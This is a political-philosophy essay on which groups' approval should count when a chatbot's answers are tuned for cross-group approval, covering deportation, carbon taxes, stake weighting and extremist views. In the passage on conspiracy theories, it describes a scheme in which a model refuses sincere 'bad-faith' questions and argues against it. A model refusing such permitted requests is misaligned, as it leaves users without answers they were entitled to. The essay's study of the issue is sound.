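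Arrhenius suggests that influence could reflect the probability that a person's interests are at stake. For example, if a deportation policy would reduce someone's well-being by 100 units, and the way a developer's chatbot answers raises the chance of that policy by a tenth of a percentage point, the person's expected loss is 0.1 units. That gives them a much weaker claim against the developer than against the government. The change in probability is the same for everyone, though, so a migrant who could lose their home still has far more at stake in the answer than a citizen who would hardly notice the policy. Answers can also harm people directly. If a chatbot portrayed migrants as criminals, its users might treat their migrant neighbours worse even if the law stayed the same.

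### People whom a survey misses

PARETO asked its participants whether they supported "enforcing mass deportations of immigrants living in the country illegally". Its quotas covered only political leaning, so nothing ensured that any participants were at risk of deportation. Some may have been, but people hiding from the authorities have a reason not to register with an online survey company. The sample also left out relatives abroad who depend on money migrants send home.

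Including more migrants in the sample would not by itself make them a side. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 100 oppose mass deportation, and four of the 50 could be deported. If those four changed their rating of an answer from 0 to 1, the average among the 50 would rise by only 0.08. So an answer could describe the migrants' situation badly and still score well with opponents of mass deportation. To detect this, a researcher would have to recruit migrants deliberately and report their ratings separately.

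On the carbon tax, the survey missed foreigners and future people. Reaching foreigners would mostly take money, since survey companies work in many countries. An advocacy group could rate answers on behalf of people who avoid surveys. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, lists representation by such groups as one form of democratic influence that works across borders.

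Advocates may not faithfully represent the people they speak for. Fung describes a study by Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues, who asked the leaders of international charities and campaign groups who they should be accountable to. The leaders' answers included donors, board members and the people their programmes serve. When asked who they were accountable to in practice, they named mainly donors and board members. A developer who gets a rating from such a group might therefore learn more about its donors' views than about those of migrants.

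Future people can't choose or correct a spokesperson. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent them, as they could represent children and animals. Stray and colleagues suggest using AI to simulate survey respondents, but they would check the simulations against ratings from real people, and people who don't exist yet can't give ratings. It is also hard to say whom a climate policy affects in the distant future. Over a century, a policy changes which couples meet and when they have children, so many people would be born only if the government adopted it. It is unclear whether the policy can make these people better or worse off, because they would not exist without it.

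Even so, it is much easier to know what future people will need than how they would rate a paragraph about a carbon tax. People alive in 2120 will need food and water and will be worse off in dangerous heat. A chatbot can describe those interests without claiming to know their approval scores.

### Having a say and being considered

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick gave what became the standard counterexample to the all-affected principle. Four men propose to a woman. Her decision will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

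Defenders of the principle have several replies. Fung's version applies only to organisations, so it doesn't cover the woman's decision. Warren limits the principle to essential interests in developing one's abilities and governing one's life, and says nobody's preferences may override another person's essential interests. Arrhenius would give the woman a veto but let the suitors try to influence her with flowers and poems, which she may ignore. These replies seem to save the principle, but they also show that having something at stake doesn't always entitle a person to a vote.

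Job candidates have more at stake in an appointment than anyone on the hiring panel, yet it would be absurd to put them on it. Miller adds the example of employees whose companies bid for a government contract. They might lose their jobs if their company loses, but they should play no part in awarding the contract, because their interest would bias a decision that ought to be impartial. He argues that, in general, people whose interests are at stake can demand that decision-makers give those interests due consideration, but that this is different from a right to take part. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, reports that some critics similarly argue that a country can owe duties to foreigners without giving them votes.

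In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini argues that people affected by a decision are not always owed a say in it, or even consideration of their interests. She gives the example of a hiring panel, which should treat candidates professionally and fairly but should not otherwise take their interests into account, because its purpose is to find the best person for the job. For instance, badly needing the salary does not make a candidate a better teacher.

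An approval score gives a side some say over the chatbot's answer. Under maximin, a side that dislikes an answer can make the chatbot choose a different one, even if every other side prefers the first. But approving an answer is quite different from awarding a contract. Bidders should not choose the winner, though it would be sensible to ask each of them whether the tender report describes their bid accurately. Cross-group approval already relies on partisans in this way, so the objection that they are biased is weaker here than it is against a hiring panel that includes the candidates.

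A stronger worry concerns the user's freedom. Arrhenius denies that disgust at what a stranger reads should give people any power over it. PARETO's raters judged answers to other people's questions, and some gave low scores because the opposing view appeared at all. A group has a legitimate complaint if an answer misrepresents it, but dislike of what someone else is reading is a poor reason to change the answer. An approval rating doesn't distinguish the complaint from the dislike.

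A developer could therefore owe everyone with a stake a fair account of their interests without giving them an approval score. An answer about mass deportation would explain what removal would mean for the people removed, their children and their employers, and what supporters say they and their communities would gain. An answer about a carbon tax would mention the expected effects on people abroad and later generations. These groups would not need to pass an inclusion threshold and could not block an answer.

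Fung and Gray describe something similar in government, where laws can oblige officials to review how a decision affects people's interests. They call this a passive form of influence, weaker than voting. That weakness is a serious drawback, because a parliament of men could always say it had considered women's interests, and women had no vote to punish it for getting them wrong. Developers could make the same claim about migrants. Where the people concerned can be reached, it would be useful to ask them in a small separate survey whether an answer describes their interests accurately. The developer could then correct mistakes without having to equalise their approval with everyone else's.

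Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, thinks the principle has little to offer on most immigration questions. He uses it to argue that settled immigrants should have easy access to citizenship, since people have a right to take part in decisions that affect their lives on an ongoing basis. But he thinks the main question is usually which policies are morally permissible, whoever decides. Temporary workers might agree to give up basic rights to be let in, but he argues that admitting them on those terms would still be wrong, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything".

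This is a good reason not to treat migrants' approval of a policy as proof that it is just. It is less helpful to someone designing a neutral chatbot, because the two sides disagree about whether mass deportation is permissible, among other things. A chatbot that ruled it out from the start would have taken a side. A neutral chatbot can report Carens's argument as one argument against the policy.

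### Weighting people by their stake

The principle can also determine how much say each person gets. In a 2010 article, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey wrote that power in any decision "should be proportional to individual stakes". Tännsjö remarks in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that proportional influence fits best with the idea that democracy is a way of adding up interests, because it takes the strength of those interests into account. Existing institutions sometimes work roughly like this. Fung and Gray give the example of parent–teacher associations, which usually admit a school's parents and teachers but not other people who live nearby.

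An AI's answers could be scored by multiplying each person's approval by a number that represents their stake. Suppose one person in a hundred follows the religious practice that the legislature might ban. Response G scores 0.20 with the followers and 0.70 with everyone else, while response H scores 0.70 and 0.60. The table shows the weighted averages for three estimates of how much more a follower has at stake than anyone else.

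| A follower's stake, relative to others | Followers' share of the total weight | Average for G | Average for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 |

H overtakes G when a follower's stake is about 20 times anyone else's. The n/k rule could also use stakes instead of headcounts, so that a group could claim a place if it held a large enough share of the total stake. The followers needed k = 100 when the designer counted heads. They would need only k = 11 if each follower's stake were ten times anyone else's, and k = 2 if it were a hundred times.

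These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows how to measure neutrally. People who rated their own stakes would have a reason to exaggerate. Stakes are easy to measure in money, but Dahl noticed that this might give more of a voice to people who pay more tax. On PARETO's question about raising taxes on the wealthy, a money measure would give the wealthy the most weight. Arrhenius thinks theorists need to develop an index of what counts as being relevantly affected, much like the measures of well-being in theories of justice. Warren's essential interests are a narrower candidate, which would count the loss of a home heavily and a mild annoyance hardly at all.

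Warren's approach might settle the case of the religious ban, but deportation is harder. Some supporters of deportation say that illegal immigration lowers their wages or makes their neighbourhoods dangerous. If they are right, their essential interests are at stake too. The designer would have to judge these claims to set the weights, and whether they are true is a large part of the political dispute. Supporters who learned that the chatbot gave their opponents three times the weight would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

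A more modest option would give the two sides equal influence and weight people by their stakes only within each side. In the earlier sample, the four migrants supplied 8% of the score for the opponents of deportation. If each of them had ten times the weight of another opponent, they would supply about 47%. The designer could do the same for supporters with the most at stake. Errors in the weights could still change which answer wins, but they wouldn't give either side more influence than the other.

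### Equal approval between unequal powers

Giving the two sides equal influence can itself look unfair. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's objection that formal equality under oppression preserves the status quo. Applied to a chatbot, the objection is that a powerful group can disapprove of any answer that describes its advantages plainly, so a chatbot that must please both sides equally will soften the weaker side's complaint until the stronger side is comfortable with it.

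Hayward's account of school segregation in Detroit suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate the city's schools together with those of its suburbs. One justice attributed the racial make-up of Detroit's schools to "unknown and perhaps unknowable factors", such as migration and private fears. Hayward points to public policy. From the mid-1930s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on a third of new American housing, and it required valuers to consider whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby. White buyers followed the subsidies to the suburbs, and decades later the result looked like the sum of private choices.

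If a user asked a chatbot why Detroit's schools were segregated, some suburban residents might prefer the account based on private choices to the one based on housing policy. A chatbot seeking equal approval could then give the two accounts similar prominence, or leave out housing policy altogether. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a well-documented history might win more approval than this example suggests. But approval measures what people find acceptable, and Hayward argues that long-standing inequalities come to seem normal.

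Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight already helps small groups, but this is true only if the group counts as a side. PARETO used two sides on deportation, and migrants had no score of their own. Equal weight can also help small groups that are already powerful. If very wealthy people formed a separate side on taxes, for example, equal weight would add to their influence.

Their warning that favouring one side would drive the other away is plausible, since PARETO's participants gave much lower scores to answers that argued for the opposing side. But a group might reasonably object to bearing the burden of keeping its opponents in the conversation. A fair account of the group's interests would reduce that burden, as long as the developer didn't remove it whenever the other side disliked it.

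Stray and colleagues start by giving each side's approval equal weight. Opponents often disagree about who holds the power, so a designer who had to settle that first would only shift the dispute to that question. Equal weight seems right as a default for the two large camps in most American disputes, where each can point to institutions that the other controls. It is less convincing when the law creates the difference in power. A citizen who supports mass deportation can vote for it, while an immigrant living in the country illegally can't vote against it and could be deported if it passes. Stray and colleagues leave for future work the question of when one side's approval should count for more.

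## Counting everyone who is bound: the all-subjected principle

The all-subjected principle holds that everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. An immigrant living illegally in the United States can't vote on American deportation law but has to live under it, so the principle gives them a claim to a say. Relatives abroad who depend on money the immigrant sends home may also have a lot to lose, but the principle generally leaves them out because they have no duties under the law.

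Robert Dahl, who had stated the all-affected principle in 1970, wrote in 1989 that every adult bound by an association's decisions should belong to its demos. He made exceptions for people who are only passing through and for those who can't look after themselves.

### Being bound and being coerced

Miller points out that "subject" is ambiguous. A state might subject people to a law by giving them a legal duty to follow it, or by having the power to force them to. Bloks (2024), in *Democratic Boundary Problems*, calls these de jure and de facto subjection. They usually go together, but Goodin and Arrhenius, in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), mention that Sweden's law against jaywalking carries no fine, so pedestrians have a duty to follow it but aren't forced to. Some theorists would include anyone who meets either condition, and others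 only people who meet both. Andrić (2020) argues that both readings give the wrong answer in some cases, such as when one country's law refers to another's.

The choice matters at borders. Arash Abizadeh relied on the coercion reading when he argued in 2008 that foreigners should have a say in a state's border laws, because the state uses force to keep them out. Claudio López-Guerra has written about the reverse case of expatriates, who can often still vote in a country whose laws they no longer live under.

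In another chapter of Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman bases the principle on law instead of force. He defines law broadly, to include the rules of any organisation that has a procedure for making and changing them. Table manners are not law in this sense, because nobody decides what they are. But if the guests at a dinner party set up a procedure for choosing rules of etiquette, everyone who has to follow the rules has a claim to help make them.

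One argument for the principle, based on autonomy, is that people who have to obey rules govern themselves only if they help make them. This idea goes back to Rousseau and Kant. Another argument is that the principle protects people against domination, which means being at the mercy of someone else's power. Miller thinks that being able to speak and vote gives people some protection, though never complete, against a government that can coerce them.

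American immigration policy shows why people might want that protection. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children. The law still applied to them, and the next administration moved to end the policy. Their safety depended on other people's decisions, which they had no vote to influence. In apartheid South Africa, a more extreme case, black South Africans had no vote on laws that applied only to them.

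In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini doubts that subjection always gives people a claim to a say. A teacher has authority over her pupils, but they don't get to set the exam. If someone tries to force their way into a flat, the police can keep them out without giving them a vote. She also finds the appeal to autonomy mostly metaphorical, since a minority that loses a vote still has to obey a law it thinks is wrong.

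These examples seem to weaken the argument from domination less. An intruder turned away by the police can go home, but residents live under the state's power every day. A government that needs residents' votes has some reason to treat them decently, including those who were outvoted last time.

### Laws that reach abroad

Robert Goodin argued in 2016 that the all-subjected principle would expand electorates. Supporters often like the principle because it seems to leave electorates roughly as they are, but he wrote that anyone hoping for this would be "sorely disappointed". States now make many laws that apply to foreigners abroad. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for instance, forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists. Goodin's chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) adds the older examples of piracy and counterfeiting a state's currency. If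 a legal duty is enough to earn a vote, nearly everyone in the world should have one on at least some American laws.

Miller replies that these laws subject most foreigners only in a formal sense, and that few non-Americans knew about them before Goodin wrote. He argues that the subjection that matters shapes a person's life by protecting some options and closing off others. American law shapes a resident's job, home and family life in this way, but hardly shapes the life of someone in Lisbon who has no wish to fund terrorists. When states make laws that bind people abroad without a good reason such as self-defence, Miller would rather they stopped making such laws than gave the whole world a vote.

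But many domestic laws don't shape people's lives much either. Valentini was extremely unlikely to steal anything when she lived in Britain, but British theft law clearly applied to her. American theft law also applied to her, in that she would have faced punishment for stealing in America. British law was more likely to affect her in practice because she spent more time in Britain. But this seems to be a difference in how much each law affected her, which is the concern of the all-affected principle.

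Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Enfranchising all subjected* by asking how many of a state's laws must apply to someone. Miller suggested in 2009 that a significant proportion must. But laws are hard to count, since one act with ten clauses can impose the same duties as ten separate acts. A few laws with heavy penalties may also matter more than a hundred minor ones, and deciding which laws matter most requires asking how they affect people. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle.

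That seems right, but subjection can still be an especially serious way of being affected. A state that can order someone to leave their home has a kind of power over them that it lacks over a foreign exporter who loses sales to a tariff. Perhaps people subject to that power should have a vote, while those affected in other ways should only have their interests considered.

### Whom a single law binds

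Even within one country, it can be unclear who is subject to a particular law. In 1917 the United States required men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. Goodin and Arrhenius, in Bowman's volume, distinguish three ways to read a law like this:

- On a narrow reading, the law binds only men of that age in the United States, so only they should vote on it.
- On a wide reading, it binds everyone in the world to register if they are ever a man of that age in the United States, so everyone in the world should vote on it.
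- On a mixed reading, it binds everyone in the United States to register if they are ever a man of that age, so everyone in the country should vote on it.

The narrow reading probably fits the ordinary meaning of "bound" best, but it gives strange results. Britain used to require foreign residents to register with the police, and on that reading only foreigners should have had a vote on the law. Sausage makers in Bavaria would have a vote on the laws about making sausages, but the people who eat them would not.

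The mixed reading produces an electorate much closer to existing ones, although it also includes resident non-citizens. Goodin and Arrhenius object that anyone who adopts the reading because of this closeness has assumed the usual electorate instead of deriving it from the principle.

### Deportation and the carbon tax

The narrow reading would be useless for choosing whose approval of a chatbot's answer to measure. On deportation, it would include the non-citizens the government could deport and leave out nearly everyone who supports deporting them. On a carbon tax, it would include only the companies and people who had to pay it.

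The mixed reading would include everyone living in the United States, citizen or not. This is close to the population in the PARETO study, which recruited people in the United States, not only voters. The principle also gives a reason to correct the sample for immigrants who avoid surveys, because deportation law binds them as much as those who answer. But the principle determines only who belongs to the population, so it would not make immigrants a side of their own.

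Resident non-citizens may also differ in how much they need a say. Bloks and Daniel Häuser argue in a chapter that people from stable and influential democracies already have some protection, because they can vote in their home country, return to it and ask its diplomats for help. Refugees and stateless people don't have this protection. A developer that surveyed immigrants separately would therefore need to seek out refugees, since a sample of foreign professionals could miss the people with the strongest claim.

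Immigration law also affects people who have not yet entered the country. Bloks thinks that refugees should have a say in border laws, but that other would-be immigrants should have one only if the state threatens them with disproportionate consequences. She separates the two groups because, on the theories of territory she considers, only the second has a duty to stay out. A supporter of open borders would deny that the second group has that duty. So a designer who used Bloks's rule to choose the population for a question about immigration would already have taken a position on part of the answer.

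A US carbon tax would bind far fewer people than it affects. A rice farmer in Bangladesh may have a lot at stake in American emissions, but an American tax would not require them to do anything. A Canadian company with a refinery in Texas might have to pay it. If only people subject to the tax counted, a chatbot could win high and equal approval from the American camps with an answer that hardly mentioned the effects of climate change abroad.

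The principle is less clear about future Americans. Goodin and Arrhenius ask how soon a law must bind someone for that person to count. A 17-year-old who is too young for a conscription law today may have to obey it next year. A child born in 2040 would live under a carbon tax if Congress passed one now and never repealed it. The principle might therefore include future Americans while excluding Bangladeshis alive today, which is hard to defend when people in both groups could suffer serious harm.

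### Whether a chatbot's answer binds anyone

Unlike deportation law, a chatbot's answer about deportation doesn't bind anyone. A user can disagree with the answer, ignore it or ask another chatbot without penalty. On a strict reading, the all-subjected principle therefore gives nobody a say in the answer, even if the answer badly misrepresents them.

Miller accepts that the principle is sometimes too restrictive. He imagines a residents' association that decides to plant trees and repaint buildings. Its decisions don't bind anyone, but he thinks he should be able to take part if he lives there, and he uses the all-affected principle to explain why. A group that a chatbot misrepresents to millions of users seems to have a similar complaint.

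People who write about public control of AI also tend to start from AI's effects. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a bottom-up approach in which the relevant stakeholders decide what norms an AI should follow. These stakeholders could be, for example, everyone the AI's alignment affects, directly or indirectly.

Beckman's broad definition of law may cover a developer's terms of use, since the company makes those rules, can change them, and can close the accounts of people who break them. Users are subject to the rules and might claim a say in them. An instruction to give balanced answers is different, because it governs how the model behaves and places no duty on users.

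Still, a default that shapes answers for hundreds of millions of people looks more like an exercise of power than a single answer does. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that people are increasingly "subject to the decisions of" AI agents. *The Right to AI* (2025) gives access to loans and university admissions as examples. One could add a chatbot's political defaults to that list. If most people relied on a few chatbots with similar defaults, switching would not help much, and users might never learn which views the chatbots had left out. A company that could tilt what millions of people read before an election would have power over them even if it never used that power.

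An applicant can't ignore a lender's refusal and take the money anyway, but someone who dislikes a summary of the abortion debate can easily read something else. *Demos21* (Center for Critical Democracy Studies, 2021) reports how Eva Erman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, answers a related objection, that people can lose autonomy without being coerced. Erman thinks her critics define coercion too narrowly, as physical force, and confuse personal autonomy with political autonomy. A rich and influential person in an autocracy may run their own life quite freely and still have no part in governing the country. By the same reasoning, a slanted chatbot could make it harder for people to think for themselves without subjecting them to the company's rule.

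The case against calling this subjection seems stronger when people have other sources they can easily use, and it would weaken if one assistant became the main way people followed the news or dealt with officials.

Government use of AI can come much closer to binding people. Erman and Furendal (2023) distinguish the governance of AI from governance by AI in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*. If an immigration agency let an AI decide deportation cases, that would be governance by AI, and the decisions would fully bind people. A chatbot on the agency's website that only explained the law would not bind anyone, though an immigrant who trusted a wrong explanation could miss an appeal deadline.

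The people subject to an AI's deportation decisions would have a claim to a say in the rules it applied. They could have that say through a legislature if they could vote. This is different from cross-group approval, since high ratings from supporters and opponents of deportation would not make an unlawful deportation order lawful.

### One chatbot in many countries

Suppose a user in Mexico asks a chatbot whether the United States should deport immigrants living there illegally. The policy would affect many people in Mexico, but few of them live under American law. A developer using the all-affected principle would survey people in both countries, while one using the all-subjected principle would survey people in the United States. Several theorists doubt that any single principle can settle cases like this.

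Miller thinks the usual debate overlooks two of three variables: constituency (who takes part in a decision), domain (where and to whom it applies), and scope (which issues are on the agenda). Oxford City Council, for example, decides on rubbish collection in Oxford but not on health services. Ideally the variables match, so that people decide their own affairs where they live. If they don't match, changing any one of them might help.

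The developer could therefore change the constituency by adding Mexicans to its survey, but it has other options. It could change the domain by giving only users in the United States the answer that Americans rated. Or it could change the scope by not using equal approval for questions about another country's policies.

Miller appeals to political equality and solidarity to choose between such options for states. He generally favours a stable group that makes many decisions together, because people who lose one vote can hope to win another. A stable group matters less for cross-group approval. Miller admits that a perfect compromise could give everyone some influence over a single decision, and an answer with high and equal approval is an attempt at such a compromise. A developer could probably use different populations for different questions without creating a group that always loses.

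It would be simpler to survey only the citizens of the country whose policy the user asks about. *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* (Rodin, 2025) defends a similar boundary for states, arguing that a state needs to be legitimate only to its own citizens. Rodin is replying to Abizadeh, who sees the boundary problem as a challenge to democratic legitimacy itself. Rodin is a political realist, which roughly means he looks for standards within politics instead of deriving them from a prior moral theory. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that Abizadeh's position makes legitimacy an undesirably open-ended question.

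Under this rule, American citizens' ratings would determine the answer the Mexican user saw. A developer could apply the rule in every country without first working out whom each policy affects and how. But the rule would leave out immigrants who live under American deportation law, and it wouldn't identify one population for Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Rodin's argument is also about what gives a state the right to rule, and a company doesn't need that right to describe a policy.

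Sofia Näsström takes almost the opposite view. She thinks disputes about who belongs to the people never end, and that this can be useful. Bloks quotes her calling the problem a "generative device that helps to foster ever new claims for legitimacy". Bloks and Miller reply that constant dispute could just as easily damage democracy, which needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions.

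A developer who followed Näsström would treat every list of sides as provisional and let people challenge it. Mexicans might win a place on the list for American deportation policy but not for American abortion law. The chatbot would still need a list in the meantime, and if the list changed every week, each camp might suspect the other of causing the changes. Reviewing it at fixed intervals would be a reasonable compromise.

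Erman's solution, which she calls a function-sensitive view, is to use both principles for different purposes. According to the Center for Critical Democracy Studies, she argues that decision-makers must publicly protect and promote the fundamental interests of everyone whom a decision significantly affects. In her view, only people subject to a decision have a right to take part in it, and only when it is coercive, so the two groups may differ.

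For the Mexican user's question, this would mean describing what deportation does to families in Mexico without giving those families an approval score. This supports the earlier suggestion that a chatbot can owe people a fair account of their interests without owing them influence over its answer. But the chatbot's answer is not coercive, so on Erman's view people in the United States have no democratic right to an approval score either. A developer might still measure their approval because it wants opponents to trust the same source, but it would then be choosing the sides for that purpose, not because democracy requires it.

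Valentini goes further and denies that any general principle determines who should have a say. The answer depends on the purpose of each practice, the values at stake and what is feasible. A donor chooses which charity to support because charitable giving is supposed to be voluntary. A teacher sets the exam for a course because this usually produces a good exam.

Her main political example comes from her own life. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union. This bothered her more than having no vote in that year's US presidential election, although she thought she had more at stake in the American result. She explains the difference partly by feasibility, since Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable. She also felt that Britain was changing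 the terms on which she had moved there.

Miller's idea of life-shaping subjection could explain why Valentini minded missing the British referendum more than the American election, but not why she didn't mind missing British general elections. Her example is limited evidence because it is one person's reaction, but it suggests that people's claims can depend on promises and expectations as well as on stakes and legal duties.

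On Valentini's view, the developer should first ask what the chatbot is for. If it is meant to give hostile American camps a source they both trust, the developer should survey those camps. If it is meant to do the same for Mexicans who disagree about how their government should respond to deportations, the relevant sides are in Mexico. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) similarly hold that who should have a say over AI depends on why people value democracy and on the reasons for extending it to AI.

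This approach seems the most useful of the five for cross-group approval, because cross-group approval has a fairly definite purpose. But it gives a lot of discretion to whoever defines that purpose. A company that said its chatbot existed to satisfy paying customers could leave out everyone else and still claim to have surveyed the right people.

### Who counts on three issues

The principles also pick out different people in local disputes. Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow a block of flats near its boundary. Neighbours in the next town might lose sunlight, but they have no duties under the first town's planning rules. The owner of the site has to follow those rules even if he lives abroad. The table compares who counts under the all-affected principle and under the narrow and mixed readings of the all-subjected principle.

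| Issue | All-affected | All-subjected, narrow reading | All-subjected, mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deporting immigrants who live in the US illegally | The immigrants, their families in the US and abroad, their employers and neighbours, and other people whose wages or safety the policy might change | Non-citizens whom the government could deport | Everyone living in the US, including those immigrants |
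| A US carbon tax | People all over the world, including future generations | Companies and people who have to pay the tax | Everyone living in the US, and foreign companies that operate there |
| A block of flats near a town's boundary | Neighbours in both towns, future tenants, the site's owner and the builder | The site's owner and the builder | Everyone living in the town, and people elsewhere who own land or build there |

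## Whether fringe and extremist positions should count

Under the all-affected and all-subjected principles, people count because of what a decision does to them, regardless of what they think about it. A neo-Nazi in Ohio has to live under American immigration law, so either principle would include him in the population for a question about that law. If sides were determined by headcount, a large enough group of neo-Nazis would be one. Many people think some views should disqualify a group, however large it is.

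Fringe and extremist positions raise different problems. A fringe position is held by very few people or accepted by almost no experts, and the belief that the earth is flat meets both criteria. An extremist position, such as neo-Nazism, rejects the equal standing of other people or the democratic process itself. Extremist positions can be very popular. For example, white voters in South Africa repeatedly elected governments that denied black people the vote.

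If a group needs the support of at least 10% of the population to count as a side, flat-earthers would be excluded, but a racist movement with that much support would be included. A rule that every side must accept the equality of citizens would exclude the racist movement but not flat-earthers, who can believe in equal rights. A designer who wants to exclude both groups needs two rules and has to justify each.

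### Flat-earthers

Stray would leave flat-earth theory out of most answers, but would include it for users who believe it and perhaps in policy debates that depend on it. He thinks that once a belief has consequences for enough people, it is better to let it "fail on the merits".

His two exceptions serve different purposes. The chatbot gives a flat-earther the arguments out of respect for that user. If a legislature were about to cancel its satellite programme because most members thought the earth was flat, other users would need the arguments to follow the debate. Neither purpose requires a survey of flat-earthers. A chatbot could explain that the horizon looks flat and water seems to lie level, then explain why ships disappear hull first and why the earth casts a round shadow on the moon.

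Flat-earthers would influence the answer only if the developer also measured their approval and used it to choose between answers. Giving them this influence is hard to defend on a factual question, since they would probably most approve of an answer that misled everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would make the chosen answers more truthful, but they call this a question for future work.

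Fisher and colleagues wrote good-faith and bad-faith questions about 17 conspiracy theories from American politics. In their scheme, a model should answer good-faith questions, such as a request for the arguments for and against a theory, and refuse bad-faith ones, such as how much longer "they" can keep it a secret.

But a person who sincerely believes in a cover-up would naturally ask how long it can last. A chatbot that refused to answer would be refusing the same users Stray wants to treat with respect, and some of them might see the refusal as part of the cover-up. A chatbot can't always tell a believer from a propagandist, but it can give both the arguments on each side, and a propagandist would have little use for the arguments against.

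### Reasonable citizens

The best-known argument for screening out extremists comes from John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how people who disagree deeply about religion and morality could live under rules that are fair to all of them. He answered that the basic rules must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, by which he meant those willing to live with others on fair terms, whether or not they are clever or well informed.

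The philosopher Jonathan Quong developed the idea further. As Pennanen explains in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, Quong calls people unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas:

- Society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit.
- Citizens are free and equal.
- Reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live.

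People also count as unreasonable if they accept these ideas but let their other aims override them.

In an interview with Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong defends excluding unreasonable people from the group to whom laws must be justified. Real people sometimes hold repugnant views, and he sees no reason to give them authority over a society's fundamental principles. He thinks theories that claim to justify the rules to everyone also exclude such people, because they imagine citizens without their worst beliefs. Matt Sleat, a critic of Quong whom Pennanen discusses, accepts part of this argument, agreeing that people deciding how to divide a cake fairly can ignore someone who wants all of it.

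Most ordinary political opponents would pass the test. For example, *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* reports that Quong regards a range of positions on abortion as reasonable. It is less clear whether supporters of mass deportation would pass. The test requires people to accept that citizens are free and equal, and a supporter of deportation may fully accept that while denying that immigrants without citizenship have any right to stay. Whether that supporter is reasonable depends on what people owe to non-citizens, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

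Quong argues that unreasonable people keep the same rights as other citizens, even though nobody has to justify the rules to them. But he thinks those rights don't protect activities meant to deny other people's equal standing, such as a neo-Nazi march. He would still be very wary of letting the state use force against such a march, because governments can abuse that power.

A developer could make a similar separation. Neo-Nazis could use the chatbot like anyone else and get an accurate description of their views from it, but their approval would not affect which answer other people saw. Losing this influence is much less serious than losing the right to speak or vote, so a weaker justification should be enough.

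### Militant democracy

Another argument for a screen is that democracies need to protect themselves. Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had left Germany for the United States after the Nazis took power, made this argument in 1937. He said fascists used free speech and elections to gain power and then abolished both, so democracies should restrict such movements before they gained power, an approach he called militant democracy. West Germany later adopted a version of it in its constitution, which allowed the highest court to ban parties that sought to destroy the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952.

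The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy the tolerant. Popper was more cautious than many people who cite this paradox of tolerance as a reason to silence extremists. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as others could answer them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved the right to use force against movements that refused to argue and taught their followers to respond with violence.

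Pennanen describes three ways followers of Rawls have proposed to contain unreasonable views: declining to argue with the people who hold them, suppressing the views only when there is a clear and imminent danger, or acting before the danger is serious. Rawls compared containing such doctrines to containing "war and disease", but he also wrote that restricting political speech always suspends democracy at least partially. Quong allows more prevention, but Michele Bocchiola objects that it is often almost impossible to tell whether a threat is real.

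This argument gives a chatbot little reason to avoid describing an extremist movement. Voters who want to defeat a party that plans to abolish elections need to know about the plan. The argument is stronger against counting the approval of the party's supporters. If a developer chose answers partly to please them, the chatbot might describe the plan in softer terms, and voters would be less prepared to resist it.

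OpenAI's published rules for its models ruled out help with violence rather than a class of opinions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists headings under which models should present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum but should not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate genocide or terrorism. Under these rules, a user could presumably ask what a racist party believes but could not get help planning an attack. The line is imprecise, and OpenAI has acknowledged that people could interpret its sentence about fulfilling requests from across the opinion spectrum in many ways.

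### The Overton window as a filter

Political scientists use "Overton window" to mean the range of policies the public treats as acceptable at a given time. The term describes what people accept, whether or not they are right to accept it. AI researchers have come to use it to choose what a model should say.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the Overton window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every answer in the window. The definition also lets developers add "top-down restrictions", and the paper's only example of these is safety.

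An answer needs only evidence or support, so a popular answer can be reasonable without any evidence. If a fifth of the population thought an ethnic minority should lose the vote, that view would be inside the window unless a developer used a top-down restriction to remove it. The definition therefore excludes flat-earthers fairly well, since they have neither evidence nor numbers, but it excludes popular extremists only through the top-down restriction, a clause that is hardly explained. Under Rawls's idea of a reasonable citizen, by contrast, no amount of support makes a person reasonable.

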